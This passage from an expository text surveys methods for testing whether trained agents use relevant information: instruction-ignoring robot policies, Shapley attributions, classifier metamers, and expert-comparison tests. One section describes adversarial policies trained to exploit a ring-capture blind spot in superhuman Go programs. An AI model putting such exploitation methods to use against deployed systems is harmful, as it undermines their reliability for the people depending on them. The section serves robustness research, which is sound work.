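A T-maze agent that always turns towards the green goal is right on half of its runs but never on both runs of a pair. An agent that guesses gets both runs right in a quarter of the pairs. An agent that always picks the wrong goal changes its action whenever the colour changes but gets no pairs right, so counting action changes is not enough.

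If the agent never changes its action, the variable does not affect its choice in these situations. As with the four T-maze agents, the test does not show which of the four faults is the cause.

Such pairs take work to build because the investigator has to know the best action in every case. Many studies make an easier change instead, so their results mean something different.

| Change | If behaviour stays the same | If behaviour changes |
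|---|---|---|
| Swap in a value that calls for another action | The variable does not guide the action here | The variable affects the action, and a switch to the new best action shows correct use |
| Delete the variable | The agent can manage without it here | The agent relied on it, or the gap itself disrupted the agent |
| Scramble it into something meaningless | The agent is probably insensitive to it here | The agent relied on it, or the strange input disrupted the agent |
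| Reword it without changing its meaning | The agent handles both wordings, or ignores both | The agent is sensitive to the wording |
| Train a new agent without it | The task can be done without it | The new agent needed it |

If an agent retrained without the variable succeeds, this shows only that the task can be done without it. The original agent may have learned to do the task differently.

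### Robots that take instructions

Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, are a good current case because the user states the task in words, which an investigator can change without touching the scene. A VLA is a robot policy built on a vision-language model, a network already trained to relate images and text. It takes in camera images, an instruction and often the robot's joint positions, and it outputs movements. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design, in which the vision-language model turns the images and instruction into internal representations, and either the same network or a separate "action expert" computes the movements from them. Developers usually train the policy on recorded demonstrations, so it can develop the same causal confusion as the driving networks that relied on the brake light.

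Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. The best VLAs succeed on more than 95 percent of its trials. However, *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' starting positions that are too small to notice.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) made seven kinds of change to these tasks and tested ten models. Rewording the instruction lowered the success rate by 25.3 percentage points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven. For one of the strongest models, OpenVLA-OFT, success fell only from 97.1 to 81.5 percent. The model might have understood the new wordings, relied on a few keywords, or made little use of the instruction. Reliance on keywords is unlikely, because some rewordings replaced the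 keywords with descriptions.

To decide between the other two, Fei and colleagues first left the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as it had with the instruction on the suite of tasks that vary the object. They then changed the goal, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. The second result is more informative because a model that had understood the rewordings should have coped at least partly with a new object name.

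Scores on reworded instructions have since risen. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2 percent on that part of LIBERO-Plus. But a high score may not show that the instruction controls the arm. In the system from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a separate planner processes the instruction first, so the rewordings never reach the action expert.

Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with a string of random letters, and the robot made almost the same movements and picked up the dressing. No action is correct for a meaningless instruction, so this shows that the robot was insensitive to the instruction, not that it chose the wrong action. They also kept the original instruction and changed the scene. When they replaced the dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the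 soup. When they left the spot empty, it reached there anyway and grasped at the air.

These are individual examples, and Zhou and colleagues do not report how often each behaviour occurred. They did measure success as they moved the target away from its usual place. The models OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the shift exceeded 0.2 simulator units, and the newer π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4. The policies seem to have learned where the object usually is, so they can ignore both its name and its actual position.

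### Why one task per scene hides the fault

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA without instructions and compared it with the same design trained with them. They used RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark with 24 tasks, and the four LIBERO suites.

| Benchmark | Success with instructions | Success without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
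| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The instructions made little difference except on LIBERO Goal. In the other three LIBERO suites, each scene goes with a single task, so a policy can choose the right actions from the picture alone. In LIBERO Goal, the same bowls, stove and drawer appear in several tasks, and the picture does not show which task the user wants.

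Lian and colleagues explain this with information theory. Let $v$ be the scene, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. The information that the action and the instruction share, once the scene is known, cannot exceed the uncertainty about the instruction given the scene:

$$I(a;\ell\mid v)\le H(\ell\mid v)$$

If every scene has one task, the right-hand side is zero. The demonstrations then contain no evidence that the instruction matters, and a policy can imitate them perfectly without using it. A test on the same scenes cannot distinguish a policy that uses the instruction from one that ignores it. However, the bound describes only the data, so a network trained on such data could still respond to a changed instruction. Finding out requires changing the instruction and observing the action.

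If a scene has $k$ tasks and no behaviour completes two of them at once, a policy that ignores the instruction can succeed on at most $1/k$ of the trials on average. LIBERO Goal has ten tasks, so the limit is 10 percent, and the policy trained without instructions reached 9.8. The normal policy reached 97.4 percent, so it must have used the instructions there, and the claim that VLAs ignore language altogether is too strong. Fei and colleagues report that blank instructions caused a significant drop only on the Long suite. This is puzzling, because the limit implies that a blank instruction should ruin performance on the Goal suite too.

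In *LangGap* (2026), Hou and Zhao built a benchmark around this limit. They kept the LIBERO scenes unchanged and wrote 59 new tasks for them, changing the object to pick up, the place to put it, the description of which bowl to take, or the type of action. They ran π0.5 for 20 trials on each new task and each of the 40 original ones.

| Tasks | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 800 | 93.8% |
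| Different object | 760 | 29.3% |
| Different destination | 260 | 0% |
| Different description of the bowl's location | 100 | 11.0% |
| Drawer action instead of moving a bowl | 60 | 31.7% |

π0.5 succeeded on 21.4 percent of the new tasks overall. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that the same model scores 84.6 percent on LIBERO-Plus, where only one of the seven changes affects the instruction and none changes what the user wants. On the Goal suite, π0.5 succeeded on 97 percent of the original tasks and 30 percent of the new ones. It can evidently use a familiar instruction to choose among familiar tasks, but it often fails when the instruction asks for something new in the same scene.

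Training on the new tasks helped only when the training set contained few tasks. Hou and Zhao raised success on a single new task from 3.75 to 90 percent, an improvement they attribute to memorisation. With five new tasks and one original task in the training set, success on the new ones rose from 0 to 28 percent. With all 40 original tasks included, it reached only 4 percent.

LangForce, the remedy from Lian and colleagues, changes the training objective instead. During training, the network computes one summary of the action from the image alone and another from the image and the instruction. An extra term in the objective favours summaries that make the instruction easier to predict than it is from the image alone. Success rose from 47.8 to 52.6 percent on RoboCasa, and from 59.2 to 80.8 percent on a real robot that had to pick up one of four vegetables. These gains are encouraging, but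 success rates do not directly measure how far the instruction controls the action.

### Wrong task or clumsy arm

A robot that fails a trial in LangGap may have ignored the new instruction, or it may have tried to follow it and lacked the skill. Hou and Zhao checked that every task was physically possible, but this does not show that π0.5 could perform the movements. To tell which happened, an investigator has to record what the robot tried to do.

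Gerigk and colleagues used a crossed design. They trained vision-language-action models (VLAs) on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, so the angle identified the task. They then tested the models with each instruction paired with the other task's angle. They counted a trial as a *shortcut* if the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl. A trial in which the robot reached for the right bowl but dropped it would count as a failure but not as a shortcut.

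The models differed greatly even though they had the same training data. SmolVLA, which is much smaller than π0 and π0.5, took no shortcuts at any of the three angle differences that Gerigk and colleagues tried. When they rebuilt it around PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0, it became the SmolVLA variant most prone to shortcuts. Training data with one task per scene can therefore lead to the fault but doesn't always, and a result for one VLA may not carry over to another.

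### Unnatural inputs and tangled variables

Deleting an input can disrupt a policy just because the altered input is unlike anything in its training data. When Fei and colleagues replaced every camera image with a black frame, success fell to nearly zero. This confirms that the policies need vision, but the size of the drop doesn't measure how much they use any particular visual detail.

Deleting an input can also understate how much a policy relies on it, if another input can replace it. With only the external camera blacked out, three of the models still succeeded on 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 percent of trials, because the camera on the robot's wrist showed enough of the scene. These success rates therefore don't measure how much the policies use the external camera when it works.

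Correlated variables are also hard to test separately. Replacing a bottle with a can changes the shape, colour and label together, so the investigator cannot tell which of them mattered. Sometimes separating the variables creates an impossible situation. In MountainCar, for example, changing the car's speed at one step without changing the earlier steps produces a history that is impossible under the simulator's physics.

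When variables are correlated, the investigator must either let them change together, which leaves the cause uncertain, or separate them, which may put the agent in a situation it has never met. In the T-maze, the unfamiliar situation is the useful test because ice on the floor could produce it. An unusual combination is a fair test of behaviour if it could arise in use, but a bad response to one that could not arise may have no practical consequence.

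### Giving each feature a share of the credit

Instead of changing one variable at a time, an investigator can estimate how much each feature of the input contributes to an action. A popular method uses *Shapley values*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a payoff among cooperating players. Here the features are the players, and the payoff is the probability of the action. Let $\tilde\pi(C)$ be that probability when the agent knows only the features in the set $C$. With $n$ features in the full set $F$, the credit for feature $i$ is

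$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\Big[\tilde\pi(C\cup\{i\})-\tilde\pi(C)\Big]$$

This is the average change in the probability when feature $i$ becomes known, over every order in which the agent could learn the features.

A policy needs a complete input, so someone has to decide what to put in place of the unknown features. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the problem with a self-driving car that follows road signs. The sign at the first junction has an arrow pointing right and a distance of 10 miles. The sign at the second has an arrow pointing left and a distance of 2 miles. The car follows the arrow and never uses the distance.

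One option is to fill in a missing feature using only situations that match the known ones (*conditional* filling). Since 10 miles always appears with a right arrow, the distance is then enough to recover the arrow. The other option is to draw the missing feature from all situations, whatever the known features are (*marginal* filling). For the right turn at the first junction, the two give different answers:

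| | Conditional filling | Marginal filling |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of turning right, both features known | 1 | 1 |
| Only the arrow known | 1 | 1 |
| Only the distance known | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Credit for the arrow | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Credit for the distance | 0.25 | 0 |

Conditional filling gives the distance half the credit for a decision it did not affect. Marginal filling avoids this, but it gives the policy signs that do not exist, such as a right arrow with a distance of 2 miles. Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional filling because a network's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret. They add that most networks use every feature a little, so a contribution of exactly zero is rare.

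Marginal filling seems better for finding a variable that the policy fails to use, because conditional filling can give credit to an unused variable that correlates with a used one. Either way, an attribution is hard to interpret unless its author states how the missing features were filled in. The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, so large inputs require estimates. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is about these estimates.

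A variable can also influence an action without being relevant to the decision. At the first junction, the arrow determines which way the car turns, but both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length, so the car would do just as well without it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, makes the general point that Shapley values of a policy explain its decisions and not its performance. Beechey and colleagues therefore calculate a separate attribution for the expected reward, which gives the arrow no credit at the first junction. At the second, where a wrong turn takes the car off the map, a car that guesses when it cannot see the arrow has an expected reward of 4 instead of 9, so the arrow gets a credit of 5.

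### Searching for inputs that the network confuses

All these methods start with a list of variables. An investigator without such a list can instead search for a case of aliasing, where the network treats two inputs alike even though the right answers differ, and then work out what distinguishes the inputs.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, did this early on for image classifiers. They built an invertible network, whose calculations can run backwards from output to image. Its output contains as many numbers as the image. A small group of them, $z_s$, gives the scores for the possible classes, and the classifier ignores the rest, $z_n$. The search then has three steps:

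1. Take the class scores $z_s$ from one image.
2. Take the ignored numbers $\tilde z_n$ from an image of a different class.
3. Run the network backwards on the combination to get a new image, $x_{\text{met}}=F^{-1}(z_s,\tilde z_n)$.

The new image looked like the second one, yet the network gave it exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Jacobsen and colleagues call such images *metamers*, a term from colour science for lights that differ physically but look the same. The network's error rate was 29.5 percent, about the same as that of standard classifiers of the time. They found the same failure in ResNet-152, an ordinary network that is not invertible, by adjusting an image step by step until its scores matched those of another image.

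In the terms used here, the information was present but unused. An invertible network cannot discard information from its input, and a new classifier trained on the ignored numbers recognised the classes more accurately than the original scores did. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to the usual training objective, which encourages a network to find features that predict the label but not to use all of them.

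To test this, they added a single pixel to images of handwritten digits, placed so that its position revealed the digit. A standard network misclassified none of the training images, but its error rate rose to 73.8 percent when the pixel was removed. Their invertible network's error rate without the pixel was 57.1 percent. They then added a second classifier, trained to predict the digit from the ignored numbers, and trained the network to make that classifier fail, so that information about the digit had to move into the scores. This reduced the error rate to 34.7 percent.

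Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that a common defence against adversarial attacks can make classifiers more likely to ignore changes that matter. Developers often train classifiers to give the same answer when an image changes by less than some amount $\varepsilon$, so that an attacker cannot fool them with tiny alterations. If a change smaller than $\varepsilon$ turns a 3 into a 5, a classifier that meets this requirement must still answer 3. A smaller $\varepsilon$ avoids this error but leaves the classifier exposed to larger changes that do not affect the digit. The trade-off would disappear if the measure of distance always agreed with human judgement, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

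Researchers tested a classifier proven to be at least 87 percent accurate on handwritten digits when each pixel's brightness changes by up to 0.4. One researcher edited 50 images by hand within that limit to make them look like other digits. The classifier agreed with human judges on only 12 percent of the edited images. The proof was correct, but it assumed that changes of this size never alter the right answer.

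Both studies concern image classifiers, whose answers people can judge at a glance. When an agent makes a long series of decisions, it may be unclear which one was wrong. Finding the wrong decision is easier in a game, because the final result shows that something went wrong.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues searched for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it chooses moves using a neural network and a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

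Wang and colleagues trained an adversary entirely on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position, so it could predict the replies to its moves. It started against weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. It first won by making KataGo pass too early. The researchers blocked that with a fixed rule and trained again. This time, the adversary learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and to capture the whole ring before KataGo defended it.

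This adversary beat the patched KataGo in all 1,048 games when KataGo did no searching. It still won 95.7 percent when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players, and it won 72 percent against the unpatched version at 10 million visits. But the adversary lost to amateurs, so it had found a specific weakness rather than learned to play well. Human experts could copy its strategy to beat several superhuman programs.

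In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, was to start a small share of its training games from ring positions. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary, and Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against them. For the second, they put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which the adversary and the program took turns improving.

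| Version of KataGo | Adversary | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | Different trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, trained on further attacks | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
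| After nine rounds of training | Fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |

Training the new adversary took less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the program it beat. Most of the new attacks still used rings but varied their size or the stones inside them. People find these versions about equally easy to defend against, but a program that had learned to handle one often lost to the next.

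The nine rounds also show why failing to find a blind spot is weak evidence that an agent has none. Several adversaries did poorly against the version of KataGo they were trained to beat, so those versions looked safe. The last adversary then beat all of those versions, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had merely got stuck.

The internal cause is only partly understood. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so it might have had trouble recognising a ring that spans many points. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a professional-level program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Ring attacks beat that program too, which rules out convolution as the explanation. They now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only opponents like itself may learn a way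 of judging whether groups are safe that works in its own games but fails on rings. The T-maze agent similarly learned a rule that worked only on its usual routes.

Tseng and colleagues say the programs fail to represent ring shapes. The win rates are equally consistent with a network that encodes the ring but does not use that information when evaluating the group's safety.

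## Comparing the agent with a better-informed judge

Comparing an agent with a person who sees more than it does can show that the agent's features lack something relevant, even if nobody can name the missing variable. This is the case when the person treats two cases differently although they look the same to the agent, and these choices predict how the cases turn out. The comparison is useful because most agents work on tasks with no sign of error as clear as a lost game of Go, and often nobody knows which variable to change in their input.

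### Swapping the judgements of matched cases

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turn this idea into a statistical test, which they call ExpertTest. Let $X$ be the features available to an algorithm, $Y$ the outcome and $\hat Y$ an expert's prediction of the outcome. The null hypothesis is that the expert's prediction carries no information about the outcome beyond what the features already carry:

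$$H_0:\; Y\perp \hat Y\mid X$$

The test has four steps:

1. Pair the cases whose features are most alike, to get $L$ separate pairs.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions. The result is one artificial data set.
3. Repeat this $K$ times, and compute the expert's error on the real data and on each artificial data set.
4. Take as the p-value the share of artificial data sets on which the expert's error is lower than on the real data, counting about half of the ties.

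If the null hypothesis is true and the features in each pair are identical, swapping the two predictions within a pair does not change the distribution of the data, so the real data should look like any of the artificial data sets. A low p-value means that the expert's predictions fit their own cases better than would be likely by chance, which is evidence that the expert is using information outside $X$.

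Suppose a T-maze agent's features at the junction contain only its location, and a person who saw the signal predicts which goal will give the reward. Take six pairs of runs, each with one green run and one purple run. There are 64 equally likely ways to swap within the pairs. If the person is right every time, only swapping nothing gives zero errors. Ties with the real data count half, so the p-value is 1/128, or about 0.008. If the person gets both runs in one pair wrong, one way to swap gives fewer errors than the real data and six, including swapping nothing, give the same number. The p-value is then (1 + 3)/64, or about 0.06. If the features did include the signal, both runs in a pair would have the same colour and the same outcome, so no swap would change the error.

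Alur and colleagues applied the test to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency-room patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding to hospital. A standard tool, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, estimates the risk from nine items such as pulse and haemoglobin. The researchers treated admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or go home and return within 30 days.

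| Rule | Patients admitted | Accuracy | Share of patients with an adverse outcome admitted | Share of other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Simple cut-offs on the score were more accurate than the doctors. Even so, among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine items, swapping the doctors' decisions increased the error in 42 pairs and reduced it in 2 (p < 0.001). In those 42 pairs, the doctors had admitted the patient who went on to have an adverse outcome and sent the other home. With 100 pairs, the counts were 5 and 1 (p = 0.061), the same counts as in the T-maze example with one mistake.

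The test does not show what the doctors knew. They may have known whether the patient takes blood thinners, which the score leaves out. The result also depends on the assumption that admission did not itself cause the outcome, but a patient in hospital may be more likely to receive urgent treatment whatever the doctor knew. Alur and colleagues argue that this bias is smaller because a different specialist usually decides on the treatment, and because the outcome also covers patients who went home and came back.

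### Why a less accurate judge can still help

A judge can have information that an algorithm lacks without making more accurate predictions. Alur and colleagues illustrate this with an outcome equal to $X+U$ plus noise, where $X$ is recorded and $U$ is hidden from the algorithm. The algorithm is given only $X$ and predicts $X$. The expert sees both variables but notices only their signs, and predicts $\text{sign}(X)+\text{sign}(U)$.

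For example, let $X$ be +10 or −10 and $U$ be +1 or −1, without noise. The algorithm is always off by 1 and the expert is always off by 9. But when $X$ is 10, the expert predicts 2 if the outcome is 11 and 0 if the outcome is 9, while the algorithm predicts 10 in both cases. The expert is therefore a poor replacement for the algorithm, but the expert's predictions are still good evidence that the algorithm's features are missing information about the outcome.

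### Cases that no available model can tell apart

Identical cases quickly become rare as the number of features grows, and images almost never match exactly. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) grouped 2,893 of the emergency-room patients by the nine items and got 669 groups, most with only a few patients.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore group cases that a chosen class of models $\mathcal F$ cannot tell apart. A set of cases $S$ is *α-indistinguishable* if no model in the class predicts the outcome much better than chance within it:

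$$\big|\text{Cov}(f(X),Y\mid X\in S)\big|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } f\in\mathcal F$$

The investigator divides the cases into such sets and checks whether the expert's predictions still vary with the outcome within each set. For models that give yes-or-no answers, Alur and colleagues prove that if some model in the class could account for everything the expert adds, the covariance between the expert's predictions and the outcome would be at most $\sqrt{\alpha/2}$ in every set. When $\alpha$ is 0.02, this bound is 0.1, so a larger covariance in any set would show that no model in the class can account for everything the expert adds.

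In the emergency-room data, seven sets were enough for the class of shallow decision trees, and the doctors' decisions still correlated with outcomes inside those sets. Adding the decisions to the predictions reduced the mean squared error only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, which was not significant. The doctors seem to have extra information, but it may improve predictions only slightly on average.

A positive result can also mean that the agent failed to use information in its input. Alur and colleagues also compared eight leading algorithms with three radiologists at detecting a collapsed lung in 500 chest X-rays. All eight algorithms gave a positive diagnosis for the same 148 X-rays. Within this group, the radiologists correctly cleared 42.9, 47.6 and 19.0 percent of the patients without the condition, while detecting 84.0, 72.6 and 93.4 percent of those with it. The radiologists saw only the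 same X-rays, so the algorithms had the information in their input but failed to use it. However, the correct answers came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, so some of the advantage may come from radiologists sharing a way of reading X-rays.

Economists have studied the reverse problem, in which a person ignores available information. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, derives a test for whether decision makers such as doctors and courtroom judges make systematic prediction mistakes given what they could have known. Researchers observe neither people's preferences nor all their information, so the test needs assumptions about both. Someone who audits a trained agent usually knows its reward and its input, and can rerun it on altered inputs. The test is therefore more useful for checking the human judge than for checking the agent.

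### From input features to hidden states

Alur and colleagues compare experts with an algorithm's features or predictions. An investigator could adapt ExpertTest to look inside an agent by replacing $X$ with the agent's hidden state $z$ at the moment of decision. Rejecting the null hypothesis would then suggest that the judge knows something relevant that the hidden state lacks. Matching cases by the agent's chosen action gives a third version. With a judge who saw the signal, the three versions should give these results for the four T-maze agents:

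| Case | Match on the full input history | Match on the hidden state | Match on the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unobserved | reject | reject | reject |
| Discarded | do not reject | reject | reject |
| Unused | do not reject | do not reject | reject |
| Overridden | do not reject | do not reject | reject |

The outcome $Y$ should be which action was best, not how much reward the agent received. If $Y$ were the reward, a judge who saw the lamp that announces a bonus could predict it better than the agent, and the test would reject even though the lamp should not change any decision. In many tasks the best action is very hard to determine, because nobody observes the reward the other actions would have produced.

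The other problem is how to measure distance between hidden states. Two states are rarely identical, so the investigator has to pair states that are merely close. Suppose a network stores its location in hundreds of large activations and the colour in a single small one. The hidden states from a green run and a purple run at the same junction will then be close together. Swapping the judge's predictions between them increases the error, so the test wrongly indicates that the colour is missing. Distance also depends on arbitrary choices of scale, since shrinking an activation and enlarging the weights applied to it changes the distances but not the policy.

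The guarantee that Alur and colleagues prove shows how quickly this can matter. For a test at significance level $\alpha$, the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis is at most

$$\alpha+\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^L\big]+\frac{1}{K+1}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how far the worst pair is from a fair coin toss. It is 0 if the features are identical, and 0.01 if the expert had a 51 percent chance of assigning the two predictions one way round and a 49 percent chance of the other. With 100 such pairs, the term in brackets is 0.63, so a test designed for a 5 percent error rate is only guaranteed to have an error rate of at most about 68 percent. The true error rate may be much lower, but the guarantee no longer protects against a false alarm.

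Alur and colleagues warn that ExpertTest does not scale naturally to high-dimensional features. Their later method looks easier to adapt because, instead of measuring distance, the investigator could group hidden states that a class of small models cannot tell apart. The investigator could then conclude that those models cannot recover what the judge knows from the hidden states, which is close to the definition of a discarded variable.

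### Finding an agent's blind spots

A judge can also assess the agent's actions directly. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) consider an agent that learns to drive in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, this agent can't distinguish a scene with an ambulance from the same scene without one, so it keeps driving when it should pull over.

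They call a simulator state $s$ a *blind spot* if the agent's action $\pi(s)$ is unacceptable in at least one real state that looks like $s$ to the agent:

$$B(s)=1\iff \exists\, s_{\text{real}}\mapsto s\ \text{such that}\ \pi(s)\ \text{is unacceptable in } s_{\text{real}}$$

A single unacceptable action therefore proves that $s$ is a blind spot. The judge cannot prove that $s$ is safe by observing acceptable actions, however many there are, because it may not yet have seen the dangerous case. If an ambulance is present in 1 of every 100 scenes that look alike, 50 random checks will all find acceptable actions about 60 percent of the time.

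The proof establishes that the agent makes an error, but not that its representation lacks a variable. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that the agent's policy is optimal in the simulator, so they can attribute the error to the mismatch between the simulator and the real world. Without this assumption, the agent may simply have learned badly. To show that a variable is missing, an investigator would then need to find a case of aliasing in which two real situations look the same to the agent but have no acceptable action in common.

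Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared five ways the judge can give feedback, using Catcher, a game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. In the altered version, the agent should avoid bad fruit but cannot see which fruit is bad. The judge was a trained policy with full information. The scores below are F1 scores on states the judge had not covered. F1 combines the share of reported blind spots that are real with the share of real blind spots that are found, and a perfect score is 1. The strict judge accepts only the best action, while the lenient judge rejects only serious mistakes.

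| Feedback | What the judge does | F1, strict judge | F1, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random states, direct verdict | Assesses the agent's action in randomly chosen states | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| Random states, own action | Shows what it would do in randomly chosen states | 0.993 | 0.833 |
| Demonstration with review | Performs the task, then assesses the agent's action wherever the two differ | 0.453 | 0.152 |
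| Demonstration alone | Performs the task, and every difference counts as a possible blind spot | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| Corrections | Watches the agent and stops it when its action is unacceptable | 0.461 | 0.520 |

A difference between the judge's action and the agent's is weaker evidence than a direct verdict, because both actions may be acceptable. Because the labels are noisy, the method estimates how reliable they are before combining them. It then trains a classifier to predict blind spots in unlabelled states. This works only if the missing variable correlates with something the agent can see, as whether a vehicle is an ambulance might correlate with its size.

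The results depend heavily on which states the judge covers. A good player stays well away from bad fruit, so demonstrations contain little about the states in which the agent gets into trouble. Corrections cover those states because the judge gives them while the agent plays. In a version of FlappyBird, under the lenient judge, an agent that never asked for help scored −316 and one that always asked scored about 13. With corrections, asking whenever the classifier predicted a blind spot raised the score to −125, and the agent asked at only 14 percent of steps. With reviewed demonstrations, the agent scored −373, worse than never asking, because the judge had marked the early states as safe and the agent then flew into danger without asking. Even the best classifier therefore closed only about 60 percent of the gap between never asking and always asking.

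### Inferring what the agent assumes

An agent that cannot see a variable may still act as if that variable had a particular value. Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, infer this value from behaviour. Their observer knows the full state and the best policy, and explains each action in three stages. First, a binary vector $b$ marks the features hidden from the agent. Second, the agent fills in each hidden feature with an assumed value. Third, the agent acts at random with probability $\eta$, and otherwise takes the best action for the state it has assumed. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each combination of $b$ and $\eta$ from the recorded actions.

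The random component matters because not every mistake comes from a blind spot. Suppose a T-maze agent turns towards the green goal on five green runs and five purple runs. An agent that cannot see the colour and assumes green would make exactly these turns. An agent that sees the colour but turns at random would make them with a probability of 1 in 1,024. Mistakes that cluster on one value of a feature suggest that the feature is missing, while evenly spread mistakes suggest noise.

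Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on an agent that had to collect green objects and avoid red ones but could not see colour. Given 100 recorded actions, the method assigned a probability of 70 percent to the correct list of hidden features. The agent's actions also fitted an assumption of green with a probability of about 80 percent. The method overestimated the noise, at 40 percent instead of the true 10 percent.

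The second test used people, who prepared dishes from memory in a mock kitchen where they could not tell the salt from the sugar. About 24 percent of their 2,420 actions were errors, but only 7 percent of all actions were errors caused by the salt and sugar. The method identified exactly these two hidden features for about 30 percent of the participants, compared with 0.2 percent for a random guess. When the researchers fixed the noise at 1 percent, the method did much worse because it wrongly attributed ordinary forgetfulness to additional blind spots.

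Because the method uses only behaviour, "hidden" here means that the agent acts as if it could not see the feature. The method would give the same diagnosis to all four T-maze agents that always turn towards green, including the two whose networks still encode the colour.

### When a person's corrections fit no known goal

Some robots learn what a person wants from demonstrations or from pushes on the robot's arm. The variable may then be missing from the robot's list of possible goals. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, describe a robot that carries a cup and knows three features of a movement $x$: its efficiency, its distance from the table and its distance from a laptop. A candidate goal is a set of weights $\theta$ on these features $\Phi(x)$. The robot assumes that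 a person with goal $\theta$ tends to choose movements with a low weighted cost:

$$P(x\mid\theta,\beta)\propto e^{-\beta\,\theta^{\top}\Phi(x)}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how closely the person's behaviour follows the goal. At 0 the person moves at random, and at very large values the person chooses almost perfectly. Designers usually fix $\beta$ in advance, so the robot settles on the goal that fits best even when it fits badly. Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate $\beta$ together with $\theta$. If $\beta$ is low for every candidate goal, none of them explains what the person did, and the robot can ask for clarification or ignore the input.

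For pushes, there is a quick way to estimate $\beta$, which the same group introduced in an earlier paper, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018). Suppose a person pushes the arm sideways, away from their body, and the cup also sinks a little. A robot that knows about the table but not about the person's body would learn to stay lower. But someone who wanted that could have pushed straight down with less effort. The estimate compares the actual push $u$ with the smallest push $u^*$ that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

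$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\,(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2)}$$

On an arm with seven joints, $k$ is 7. If the smallest sufficient push has a squared size of 1, an actual push with a squared size of 1.2 gives an estimate of 17.5, and one with a squared size of 26 gives 0.14.

In a test with 12 people, the estimate was significantly higher when they corrected a feature that was in the robot's representation (p = 0.0017). Another study with 12 participants compared robots that learned from every push with robots that took the estimate into account. The robots that used the estimate ended up closer to the intended movement when the feature was missing, and the two kinds did not differ significantly when it was present.

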